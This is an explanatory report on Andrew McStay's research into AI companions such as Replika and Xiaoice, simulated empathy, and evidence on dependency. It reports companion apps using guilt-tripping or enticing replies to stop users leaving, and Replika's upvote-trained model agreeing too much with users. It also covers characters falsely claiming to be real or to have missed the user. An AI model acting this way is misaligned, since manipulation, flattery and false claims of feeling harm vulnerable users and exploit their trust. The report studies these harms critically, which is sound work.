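# Andrew McStay on AI companions, Replika and simulated empathy

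## Who is Andrew McStay, and how did the chatbots he studied work?

Andrew McStay is Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales and director of its Emotional AI Lab. According to his staff profile, Bangor University's *Andrew McStay*, the lab studies artificial intelligence that "interprets emotion and emulates empathy". McStay first studied how AI interprets emotion. His books *Emotional AI* (2018) and *Automating Empathy* (2023), both listed in the Emotional AI Lab's *Outputs*, cover technologies that use cameras, microphones, wearable sensors and text analysis to infer a mood or an intention from a face, a voice or a message. Companion chatbots, meaning conversational AI systems that people use or companies sell for friendship, romance or emotional support, extend that subject because they also simulate emotion in response. McStay advises British regulators on such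 systems, and he chaired the group that developed a 2026 engineering standard for them, IEEE 7014.1.

McStay uses "emulated empathy" to mean the use of AI to appear to understand and care about a person. The Emotional AI Lab observes that chatbots do this sometimes by design and sometimes as a by-product of how their makers built them. His term "synthetic personality" means the character a user meets in the chat. This character has lasting behaviours, traits and habits, seems to have a past that formed them, and can change somewhat. Designing one is difficult because the same product has to suit people of very different backgrounds, in countries with different laws and manners, and still seem like a consistent character to each of them.

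In *Replika in the Metaverse*, McStay (2022) examined two AI companions, Replika and Microsoft's Xiaoice. The paper came out in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the versions of both systems he described predate ChatGPT.

### Replika

The American company Luka launched Replika in 2017, and by 2022 it had more than 10 million users. Luka marketed it as a "compassionate and empathetic AI friend" and as a support for people who were depressed, suicidal or isolated. Users named their Replika, chose its looks and gender, and could view it through a phone's camera as a figure standing in the room. They could have a Replika as a friend for free, but had to pay to make it a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, or to have romantic and erotic conversations with it.

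Replika used scripts for some replies and a language model for most others. In an undated post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, the company says it wrote scripts with cognitive behavioural therapists for panic, anxiety and sleeplessness. It also says that messages about self-harm trigger a reply from a hand-picked set, so that the model cannot generate a bad one.

That model was at first GPT-3, which OpenAI rented out as a service. Denis Fedorenko, an engineer at Replika, described the switch away from it in a set of Russian slides, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"). He listed GPT-3's drawbacks as its price, the lack of direct access for experiments and the duty to follow OpenAI's terms of use. His team took the older, freely available GPT-2 and trained it further on Twitter dialogues. They tried increasingly large versions and judged each by the share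 of its messages that users marked with a thumbs-up. Then they trained the model again on the old GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted, and rated the final version above OpenAI's service.

McStay writes that Replika's model has 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), half as many as GPT-3, but the comparison is far off for the full GPT-3. Fedorenko's slides identify the 774-million model as GPT-2 Large. According to an archived reference page titled *Replika*, the next size up, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters and is under 1% of the size of GPT-3, so Replika's model is roughly 0.5%. The error may have come from a comparison with GPT-2 XL, which Fedorenko's team also tried and which is almost exactly twice the size of Replika's model, though this is a guess. McStay's argument doesn't depend on the comparison, but the correction matters for understanding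 the technology because it shows that people were forming attachments to a very small model.

For each incoming message, the system generated about ten candidate replies. According to McStay, a second model of a type called BERT, which analyses text in context, then predicted which of them the user was most likely to upvote. Luka therefore used users' approval both to train the model and to choose among its replies. In Replika's post, the company concedes that because people tend to upvote replies that agree with them, the model "may start agreeing too much". It could even agree with a user who typed that he was not good enough. The company says this happens because the model has no emotions and responds to the literal meaning of the sentence, whereas a friend would recognise a wish for comfort.

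### Xiaoice

Microsoft launched Xiaoice ("Little Ice") in China in May 2014. McStay credits it with more than 200 million users in Asia. Its engineers, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), report 660 million across five countries by July 2018 in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. They say they sorted millions of users by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or improper requests, found that most of the "desired" users were young women, and so gave the Chinese version the persona of an 18-year-old girl who was "reliable, sympathetic, affectionate" and funny.

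Zhou and colleagues use the term "empathetic computing" for a sequence of steps that runs on every message. In an example invented for this report, a user has been telling Xiaoice about a visit from his sister Mei, and now he types, "She forgot my birthday."

The message is the query, Q, and the conversation so far is its context, C. The software first rewrites Q to make sense on its own by identifying the people and things mentioned, replacing pronouns with names and completing half-sentences. The result is the contextualised query, Qc, which here is "Mei forgot my birthday."

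Classifiers then build a profile of the user, called eQ. One detects whether he has kept to the topic or changed it. Another sorts the message into one of 11 kinds of intent, such as greeting, requesting or informing. A third picks one of five emotions and tracks how it has changed during the conversation, and a fourth labels his opinion of the topic as positive, negative or neutral. The profile also includes stored facts about his age, gender, interests, occupation and personality. For the birthday message, eQ might contain "same topic, informing, happy turning to sad, negative, male, 24, student, likes cooking".

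The system uses this to compute a second profile, eR, for the reply it has yet to write. Simple rules derive the reply's intent, emotion and opinion from those in eQ, and a fixed file supplies Xiaoice's age, gender and temperament. Here eR might specify a reply that stays on the subject of the birthday, takes the brother's side and sounds like a warm 18-year-old.

The four items together make up the dialogue state, s = (Qc, C, eQ, eR). The state decides which of some 230 skills takes over. An extremely negative emotion, for instance, sets off a comforting routine. Ordinary talk goes to a component called Core Chat, which collects candidate replies from three places:

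- a database of past exchanges, which yields up to 400 candidates (by 2018, Xiaoice drew 70% of its replies from its own earlier conversations with users)
- a database of sentences from public lectures and news quotations, which yields up to 400 more
- a neural network that writes up to 20 new replies

The neural network combines the two profiles using the formula v = σ(W_Qᵀe_Q + W_Rᵀe_R), where the W's are tables of learned weights and σ maps each resulting number to a value between 0 and 1. The network uses the combined list of numbers, v, when it calculates every word it writes, so empathy at this point is an extra numerical input that influences the choice of words.

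A ranking model scores each candidate on how well it fits the message and the whole conversation, and on how closely its emotional profile matches eR. For replies from the database of past exchanges, the model also compares the new message with the one that originally drew the reply. The system then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold.

The ranking model was trained on examples graded from 0 to 2. (McStay says the scale scores the reply the system has chosen, but the engineers say it labels the training examples.) A 0 means the reply is unempathetic or irrelevant and will probably end the conversation. A 1 is acceptable and will probably keep the conversation going. A 2 is empathetic, fits the persona, pleases the user and will probably move the conversation forward. In the birthday case, "Many people have birthdays in May" would get a 0, "Did she say sorry?"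 a 1, and "Then I get the first slice of cake! What are we baking?" a 2.

In one real training example, a user complains of a stomach ache. Advice that exercise is healthy scores 0, asking whether the user has been drinking hot water scores 1, and inviting the user to come and talk to Xiaoice as a distraction scores 2. On this scale, being empathetic and prolonging the chat count as the same thing, and the invitation to talk ranks above the better medical question.

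### Conversation-turns per session

Following the same logic, the engineers measured success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between the user and the chatbot in one sitting. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over millions of active users and periods of one to six months, because a bot can inflate the count for a day with empty questions but will lose users later. They also proposed a "time-sharing test", under which a machine counts as empathetic if a person enjoys its companionship.

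The first Xiaoice, in 2014, averaged 5 conversation turns per session (CPS), and the sixth generation, in July 2018, averaged 23. For comparison, the paper gives 1 to 3 for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between people, the latter from the team's own user study. The paper's figures suggest that the empathy software did not produce this increase. Xiaoice had already reached 23 with its fourth generation in August 2016, two years before the empathetic computing module came out. When the team tested the module on users of the Chinese network Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. If the module caused that rise, it attracted and kept users rather than lengthening their chats. Zhou and colleagues do credit it with holding the average at 23 while they added practical skills, such as controlling lights,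 that tend to shorten a chat.

The longest typed conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. The team limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health.

### The nine empathy vectors and the Metaverse

From the two systems McStay drew nine "empathy vectors". An empathy vector, in his sense, is a property of chatbot empathy that designers can carry into new settings without loss. (Zhou and colleagues use the same phrase for the profiles eQ and eR, which are something else.) His nine are:

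- recognition of human feelings and states
- understanding of what the user intends
- response to the user's needs
- the goal of extending engagement over time
- many-facedness, the capacity to suit people of very different backgrounds
- a stable personality that suggests a character formed by a past
- cultural contingency, meaning that topics, speech and gender roles vary with place
- the need for self-disclosure, in which users tell the chatbot private facts or feelings, which deepens and lengthens the relationship
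- growth through experimentation, such as showing two versions to different users and keeping the one that does better

The first three follow the Xiaoice engineers' description of their framework almost word for word. The rest are more McStay's reading of how such products work as businesses and as characters, and a few are critical. For cultural contingency, he has in mind Xiaoice's teenage persona and research by Depounti, Saukko and Natale on Replika users on Reddit, who wanted a "girlfriend" that served their needs but seemed sassy and independent.

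McStay was looking at a new setting, the Metaverse, a loose name for shared, immersive virtual worlds that people would enter through many kinds of device. This was a reasonable choice in 2022. Facebook had renamed itself Meta and promised to be "metaverse-first", and the chipmaker Nvidia was working towards photorealistic worlds with simulated light and gravity. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, described a user who puts on augmented-reality glasses in the morning and hears Replika ask about last night's dreams. McStay took no position on whether the Metaverse would ever arrive. He used it as a demanding test case, asking what a companion's empathy would still lack if it had a lifelike body and fluent speech. He also considered a philosophy popular among the people building the Metaverse, the physicist John Wheeler's "It from Bit", which holds that every physical thing derives from yes-or-no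 units of information. If this is true of everything, a computer could in principle simulate empathy in full, but McStay replies that the moral part would still be missing.

Companions have since spread mainly through phones and browsers. Replika, under a new chief executive, now promises "AI that cares". A software directory's entry, *Replika AI Companion*, notes that under the privacy policy of October 2026 other companies' models generate the replies, so Replika no longer uses its small in-house model. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, a third of whom said they had an AI companion. Many people also find company in general-purpose assistants that were not sold as friends. When OpenAI moved to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested until the company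 reversed the decision. Kuyda had faced similar revolts at Replika years before, and in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025) she likened changing the model to replacing someone's partner.

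## Why does McStay say simulated empathy lacks a moral part?

People who grow attached to a companion chatbot often do so because it seems to understand and care about them. In his 2022 paper McStay asked whether this is real empathy. He answered that a computer can have part of empathy but not the part that matters morally. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

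1. Part of empathy consists of reading what a person feels and intends, and responding suitably.
2. A computer can do this part, and may come to do it as well as people do.
3. Empathy also has a moral part. Someone who understands what another person is going through becomes, to some extent, responsible to that person.
4. This responsibility grows out of co-presence, the experience of being with another person and understanding them in the moment.
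5. A chatbot has no such experience, and the company behind it has interests that differ from the user's. However well the chatbot reads people, it takes on no responsibility to them.
6. Computed empathy is therefore incomplete. It is also potentially dangerous, because a system that draws out private feelings without any responsibility to the person leaves room for exploitation.

### The case for machine empathy

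McStay first presents the case against his own view. He takes Wheeler's "It from Bit", the idea that everything physical is fundamentally information, and adds the philosopher David Chalmers's view that minds are "substrate-independent", meaning that a mind depends on how its parts are organised, not what they are made of. If both are right, a powerful enough computer could simulate a whole human mind, including its empathy.

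An obvious reply is that a simulation of rain makes nothing wet. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, took a similar view of its conversation, calling it a parody of empathy because he thought real empathy meant taking part in the patient's experience of a problem. But some simulations do the real thing, as a simulated calculator does when it adds. The dispute is whether empathy is more like rain or more like addition, and Wheeler's physics can't settle that. Even if empathy is like addition, this tells us little about Replika, whose small model predicted replies that users would like and didn't simulate anyone's brain.

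Theory-theory allows for machine empathy without a simulated brain. It holds that people understand each other by applying a theory, or set of general rules, about how situations, behaviour and feelings are related. Suppose a woman sees a colleague put down the phone and stare at the wall, and infers that he has had bad news. She can't observe his feelings directly, so she relies on the phone, the stare and what she knows about phone calls. Software can use the same kind of evidence, though it will make mistakes, as people do. McStay cites Luisa Damiano and colleagues, who argue that an empathic robot needs no "interiority", only the ability to coordinate with its partners and surroundings, and that the same is true of people.

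McStay cites Alvin Goldman's book *Simulating Minds* for theory-theory, an odd choice because Goldman is a leading defender of the rival view, simulation theory. Simulation theorists hold that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other's place and noticing what they would feel or decide. This view helps a sceptic about chatbot empathy more than theory-theory does. Software can follow rules about grief without being able to grieve, but if Goldman is right, people usually understand a grieving friend by drawing on their own capacity for grief.

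Mirror neurons might give empathy a physical basis. In the 1990s researchers found cells in monkeys' brains that fired both when a monkey performed an action and when it watched an experimenter do something similar. Later studies reported a similar overlap in people. If empathy is just matching electrical activity in two brains, someone who accepts It from Bit can treat it as information and expect a machine to reproduce it.

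McStay doubts the neuroscience, drawing on Gregory Hickok's *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014). Researchers can rarely record single cells in a healthy human brain, so most studies of people measure very large populations of neurons and can't identify a mirror neuron directly. The shared firing may also help an observer choose her own next action without helping her understand the other person's. And macaques have mirror neurons but don't act much like people.

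McStay argues that the moral part of empathy would be missing even from a machine that read people accurately and matched their neural responses. His case therefore doesn't rest on Hickok's objections or on the mistakes chatbots make.

### From understanding to responsibility

McStay draws on several traditions for the moral part of empathy. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), based morality on "fellow-feeling", which people reach by imagining themselves in another's situation. McStay takes from Kant the idea that concern for others is a demand of reason as well as a feeling, because respect for autonomy has to be mutual. He takes the idea of co-presence from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, held that people find traces of selfhood in one another and that community rests on this.

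McStay also draws on Ubuntu, an African tradition of thought in which people become fully human through their relations with others. The philosopher Mogobe Ramose describes its principles as "sharing and caring for one another". In this view, people who empathise become more human by acting for others.

These thinkers don't all support the claim that understanding someone makes you responsible to them. Smith was mainly explaining how people come to approve or disapprove of conduct. Kant distrusted sympathy as a ground for duty, and in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* he denied moral worth to help given from sympathy alone. People also owe things to strangers they don't understand. But McStay needs only the weaker, plausible claim that understanding adds to what we owe. Someone who realises that a friend is suicidal has a duty that an acquaintance who noticed nothing doesn't have.

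McStay's example of understanding without morality is the sadist, who accurately recognises another person's pain and uses it to manipulate them. He calls this the opposite of moral responsibility and says that sadists become less human by their acts. The example shows that reading people well is not enough for empathy in his sense, but it is less useful as a comparison with chatbots. His word "responsibility" covers both having a duty and feeling moved to fulfil it. The sadist lacks only the feeling, and we blame him because he has a duty to his victim and violates it. A chatbot of the kind McStay describes has neither the duty nor the feeling.

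The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is more hopeful about machines, and has proposed an "Ubuntu robot" that would serve the interests of the family, the group and the community. McStay agrees with much of this, and thinks chatbots with Ubuntu values could do some good, especially in the West. Replika already suggested ways to resolve difficulties with friends, and told users to stop chatting if they were spending too much time on it.

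McStay replies that programming good values into a chatbot doesn't supply the "lived sense of moral responsibility" that comes from feeling that one has understood somebody. The feeling can be brief and the understanding can be wrong, because the experience of co-presence is enough to make a person want to do right by the other. For the same reason, he doesn't think training a chatbot on the words of therapists and moral authorities would be enough. Even a chatbot that could sense a crisis would be faking intimacy. He concludes that empathy can be computed, but that the result is "incomplete, weak and potentially dangerous".

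### Weak and strong empathy

In the 2022 paper, McStay refers to a "weak account of empathy" but doesn't name its opposite. In a later guest post about the emotion-AI company Hume, McStay and Bakir define both weak and strong empathy. Weak empathy is the ability to sense, profile and interact with people's emotional states at scale. Strong empathy is the human ability to share feelings, experience solidarity and take moral responsibility for others. They say that AI excels at weak empathy but fundamentally lacks strong empathy. They worry about products that use weak empathy to imitate strong empathy, with no care or accountability behind it.

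The new terms are clearer, but they also change the argument. In 2022 McStay said that the missing component was morality, not common experience. Strong empathy now includes shared feeling, so a machine without feelings can't have it, whatever its morals. He has also become a little more willing to credit machines with some empathy. In the abstract of *Emulated Empathy* (2025), he allows that AI systems may "arguably possess functional aspects of empathy", though he still sees a fundamental difference from human empathy.

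In *The hidden influence*, McStay (2024) uses ghostbots, interactive AI recreations of dead people, to discuss presence, the sense that something or someone is really there. He illustrates it with the difference between seeing a picture of a forest and feeling that one is standing among the trees. People can feel presence even when they know it is an illusion. Björn Ulvaeus of Abba told the BBC that audiences at the group's show of digital avatars know intellectually that Abba are not there but feel that they are. The mother of the murdered rapper Biggie Smalls said "That's my Christopher" when she saw his digital double.

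This helps to explain why weak empathy can affect people so strongly. McStay cites Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face calls for an ethical response. A grieving daughter might feel that call from a ghostbot of her father, although McStay says even the most sophisticated AI system "does not care about anyone". He proposes a "temporal firewall", a delay between a death and any digital resurrection, to protect the recently bereaved. He accepts that some cultures may see this differently, such as the Yolmo of Nepal, who treat death as an occasion for creating a new reality.

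The paper also changes the meaning of co-presence. In 2022 co-presence was something chatbots lacked, but in 2024 it is one of the factors designers can use to make a "synthetic other" feel real. The two uses are compatible if co-presence can be one-sided, so that the user feels she is with someone while the chatbot feels nothing. But then she can't tell from her experience which kind of empathy she is getting.

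### Objections to the argument

A company might carry the responsibility that its chatbot lacks. A hospital has no feelings, but it owes its patients care, and courts can enforce that duty. McStay considers Abba's show sincere because the band members chose to make it and meant what they were doing, so the avatars themselves don't have to mean anything. Replika's makers could likewise answer for what the chatbot does to its users. McStay and Bakir list "fiduciary misalignment", meaning doubt about whose interests the AI serves, among the risks of emulated empathy, and a company could reduce that risk by changing what it rewards. But a company can't understand each of its millions of users in the moment, so it can't provide the solidarity in McStay's account. Accountability may still be more useful than solidarity to a user in danger.

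McStay sets aside whether a machine must share a person's feelings, but he bases responsibility on co-presence, which he describes as an experience. If only a being with experiences can have co-presence, his argument depends on whether machines can be conscious, which he hasn't tried to settle. And if Chalmers is right that minds don't depend on their material, a complete simulation of a person would have co-presence too. McStay also says that responsibility arises partly from two people "being human (so equal)", but this excludes machines by definition. His conclusion is safest if he limits it to systems that have no experience. That would still cover Replika and Xiaoice unless they feel something, and few people believe they do.

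A lack of moral values also doesn't prove exploitation. A thermometer, for example, has no moral concern for anyone, yet it exploits nobody. McStay says only that the lack of moral values gives "scope for exploitation", which is as much as the argument supports. To show that exploitation happens, he needs further facts about who profits and how. He points to companies that rely on users' self-disclosure and measure success by engagement. Much of this criticism would not apply to a charity that ran a companion without those incentives, even if its chatbot had no more moral concern than Replika.

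It might seem that the cure is to build a companion that really cares. VandenHombergh (2026), in *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship*, argues that this would create a new victim. He defines exploitation as taking unjust advantage of someone, and reasons like this:

1. A companion that really cares about a user wants to be her friend.
2. If it wants this, human beings made it want this.
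3. If they did, the user exploits the companion by befriending it.
4. People shouldn't befriend a companion if doing so exploits it.
5. So people shouldn't befriend a companion that really cares.

VandenHombergh acknowledges that the third step is the most controversial. He argues that real friendship requires the ability to want something else. Designers would have to give the companion this ability and then make sure it always chose the user, which he calls rigging. He compares it to a version of *Romeo and Juliet* in which the Capulets raise Juliet from infancy to love Romeo, and Romeo learns of this and proposes anyway.

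One objection is that parents and teachers also shape what children want. VandenHombergh replies that education is, at least ideally, for the child's own good, whereas the rigging is for the user's. Another objection is that the companion enjoys the friendship and would not otherwise exist. He replies that someone bred to love unpaid work would still suffer an injustice. These replies are reasonable, but if designers gave a companion broad curiosity and warmth and let it turn people down, it would be much less clear that anyone had rigged it. VandenHombergh thinks such a design would defeat the commercial purpose, since the product has to more or less guarantee a friend.

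The two arguments raise a problem for the makers of companions whether or not a companion cares about its users. McStay argues that a companion that doesn't care offers only weak empathy and leaves its users open to exploitation, while VandenHombergh argues that users exploit a companion that does care.

### Judging empathy by its effects on the recipient

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask instead whether AI's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, and set aside the debate over whether AI can be empathic. They argue that people who feel heard and cared for may be better off, whatever the source. They also see some advantages over human empathy. In their own trials, ChatGPT didn't tire, avoid strangers, favour one ethnic or religious group over another, or break fairness rules to favour someone it was comforting.

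McStay also expects chatbots to do some people good, so the disagreement is about whether a good effect is enough. A con man can make a lonely widow feel heard for months, but nobody who knew his purpose would call that empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues guard against part of this deception by requiring that users know they are talking to an AI. They also warn that chatbots could manipulate people on behalf of their creators, and that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour. They say empathy has to come with "moral discernment", which brings back part of McStay's moral requirement, but they leave open whether AI is capable of such discernment.

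Experiments since then show how good the expressions have become. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four preregistered studies with 556 people, who read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and picked the better one.

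| Study | Authors of the human replies | Did raters know who wrote each reply? | AI rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five online participants, chosen from ten for their empathy | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | The same five | Half of them did | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | Five trained crisis-line volunteers | Half of them did | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

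Labelling the replies reduced the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it. In the third study, the AI led by 0.83 points when raters didn't know the author and by 0.38 when they did. In the fourth, raters scored the AI's replies higher on "caring", at 3.24 against 2.69, although they knew a machine had written them. But they were judging the text, and a reply can express care well without its author caring. They were also reading about other people's troubles, and the crisis volunteers had trained for telephone calls.

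Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the effect of the "human" or "AI" label alone. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a person. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

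The effect depended on the kind of empathy. The Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarising the studies in *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, reports that the label made almost no difference when the reply mainly showed understanding, but did when it expressed shared feeling or concern. Some participants even chose to wait for a human who would read their story but not reply. This is close to McStay's division between weak and strong empathy, though the participants had probably never heard of it. The result suggests that recipients care about more than the words, but it doesn't prove that the distinction is morally important, since people can be prejudiced against machines.

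People's choices show a similar split. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine themselves in various situations and choose between two decks of replies, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants chose the human deck 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time in the first three studies, but rated the AI replies higher. The difference was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and about 0.2 points in the third, which used better human replies. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who dislike AI had less influence on its scores.

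*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests that people might prefer genuine human empathy, even when it is worse worded, because it changes what they expect from a relationship, including how close it is and how committed the other person will be. Empathy that is automated or takes little effort is a weaker sign of closeness and commitment. This is similar to McStay's idea of responsibility, but seen from the recipient's side. If a friend says "Call me tonight", you can expect her to pick up and blame her if she doesn't. A companion chatbot will answer more reliably than most friends, but the company can change or retire it, and the chatbot has made no commitment that anyone could hold it to.

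## Do companions create dependency and manipulate their users?

McStay's warning that companion chatbots leave room for exploitation depends on a mechanism he described in 2022. People get little out of a companion unless they disclose things about themselves. Disclosure also makes the relationship feel closer, so they come back and disclose more. The company earns money from their continued use, so it benefits from their attachment whether or not they would be better off leaving. McStay writes that self-disclosure sustains "the chatbot's existence (and the business interest behind it)".

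Suppose a man downloads a companion app after his divorce. Chatting with it about football bores him, but he feels understood after an evening describing his marriage, so he returns the next night. After six months he has told the app things that none of his friends know. If he cancelled his subscription, he would lose the only place where he has told the whole story, even though nobody at the company set out to trap him.

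The studies McStay cited were small, and most were fairly favourable to chatbots. Ho and colleagues had 98 people talk about themselves in an online chat with a person, whom some believed to be a chatbot, so the experiment tested beliefs about chatbots rather than the software. Both groups benefited about equally, and talking about feelings helped more than reporting facts. Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users, whose conversations had moved from small talk to their feelings as their trust grew. Xie and Pentina studied 14 users and thought social chatbots could help with mental health, but warned of addiction and harm to real-life intimate relationships. Ta and colleagues read user reviews and concluded that people opened up more because they knew Replika wasn't human and wouldn't judge them.

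These studies support McStay's claim that disclosure and closeness grow together. They couldn't show how often this ends badly, and interviews with current users leave out people who have stopped using the app.

### Self-disclosure and well-being

A much larger study has since looked at disclosure directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.ai, a platform where people chat with user-created characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026. The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. They also collected 464,687 chat messages from 237 of the participants.

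Only 11.8% of participants said they used chatbots mainly for companionship, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their favourite one. People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being. This held whether the researchers identified companionship use from the stated purpose, the descriptions or the chat histories.

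For disclosure, the main result comes from this equation, which leaves out control variables such as age and gender:

W = 4.43 − 0.28C + 0.08D − 0.38(C × D)

W is well-being. C is 1 for people who use chatbots mainly for companionship and 0 for everyone else. D is how willing a person is to disclose things to chatbots, compared with the average. Among people who used chatbots mainly for other purposes, such as fun or work, each extra unit of disclosure was associated with well-being that was 0.08 higher. Among those who used them mainly for companionship, it was associated with well-being that was 0.30 lower (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Disclosure was therefore associated with lower well-being only among people seeking companionship.

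This result is less secure than the one about companionship. It depends on about 133 people, the 11.8% who chose companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers sorted participants by their descriptions instead, the effect shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

The study also can't show cause, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they measured everything at one point in time. Confiding in a chatbot might make people unhappier, or unhappy people might have more to confide. The chat histories make the second explanation plausible. Of the high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. According to an account from Stanford University (2026), disclosure between people usually goes with higher well-being, and Zhang and Zhao suspect chatbots are different partly because they can't share anything personal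 in return. This would fit McStay's view that mutuality is missing, but the survey didn't test it.

Zhang and colleagues found that participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and disclosed more to them. They found no sign that having few friends mattered less to the well-being of people who used chatbots for company, as would be expected if companions made up for a lack of friends.

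*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect. It uses Reddit posts to compare people who had taken up companions such as Replika with similar people who hadn't. Companion users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but their posts also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching similar users rules out some other explanations, but not all. If a man downloads Replika the week after his wife dies, his posts will become sadder with or without the app. The researchers also interviewed 18 people, who described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from others.

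### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence in favour of companions comes from experiments on loneliness. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* reports that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, describes a study in which participants talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They became less lonely, mainly because they felt heard.

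A week is too short to tell whether the relief lasts, or whether people come to need the companion to get it. Relief and dependency can go together, since people tend to return to whatever makes them feel better. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* summarises research on ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which most people formed no emotional relationship with the chatbot. In the minority who did, heavy use went with loneliness, less socialising and emotional dependence, though this is again a correlation.

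*AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic, concludes that the net effect of companions is still an open question. It says the design features that reduce loneliness can also produce dependency, isolation and manipulation. For example, a companion that answers at 3 a.m. may help someone through a bad night, but may also keep him from calling his brother.

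### Manipulative replies to a goodbye

The evidence for manipulation is stronger than the evidence for dependency. De Freitas and colleagues studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which would clearly signal to the app that the user is about to go. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

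The researchers then tested six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. In each of 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of the goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others tempted the user to stay, for example with a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken. Some companions behaved as if they could physically stop the user from leaving.

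The study included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as a contrast. Flourish used none of these tactics, and it had no adverts or paid extras at the time. One app can't prove that money explains the difference, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave without trying to stop them.

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults to measure how manipulative farewells affect people. The farewells increased participants' activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, so the added engagement could include complaints.

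These findings support McStay's claim that companions can serve a company's interest against the user's, but they don't support every step of the mechanism he proposes. The participants came from the general public and had no long history with the chatbot, so the tactics worked without deep attachment or months of disclosure. The tests of the apps also don't show whether anyone designed the replies. A language model trained on romantic fiction might generate pleas for a user to stay without being instructed to. The company would still be responsible for noticing this and stopping it.

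The tactics may not be good for business, either. In the final experiment, they made people more likely to say they would quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally liable. Needy or coercive replies had the strongest effect. A company that tracked only session length would see that the tactics kept people talking but miss these risks, which is one reason Xiaoice's engineers averaged conversation-turns per session over months.

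Attachment is easier to see in users' reactions when Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, which De Freitas and colleagues compare to grief. Luka restored the feature for existing users the next month. These reactions show that a company can take away, overnight and without asking, something its users have come to depend on. They don't show that the relationships were harmful, since people also grieve for things that were good for them. The users' attachment also gave them some power over the company, because so many of them protested.

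### Character.ai and the 2024 lawsuit

McStay and his Bangor colleague Vian Bakir examined the risks to vulnerable users in *Move fast and break people?* (Bakir and McStay, 2025), a paper on the design of Character.ai and the first civil lawsuit against it in the United States.

They worry that users may confuse role-play with real life. Even if an on-screen notice says the characters are fictional, a character that stays in role may still answer "yes" when a user asks if it is real. They also worry about models that perform "edgy" characters without constraints. Unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot playing someone cruel or seductive can respond to the user's own confession.

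Bakir and McStay's third concern is dishonest anthropomorphism, meaning human-like design that misleads people about what a machine is or does. An example would be a character that claims to have missed the user all day. They argue that this, together with emulated empathy, can confuse people and detach them from reality. They accept that companions have benefits. They make recommendations for design and governance, and want ethical frameworks that keep users safe without halting innovation.

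The chat histories that Zhang and colleagues collected confirm that such role-play is common, at least among adults who volunteered their chats. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of sessions, and role-play with dark or taboo themes in 30.7%. These figures show how many people are exposed to the risk but not how many are confused, since most people who write a love scene with a chatbot may know that it is a story.

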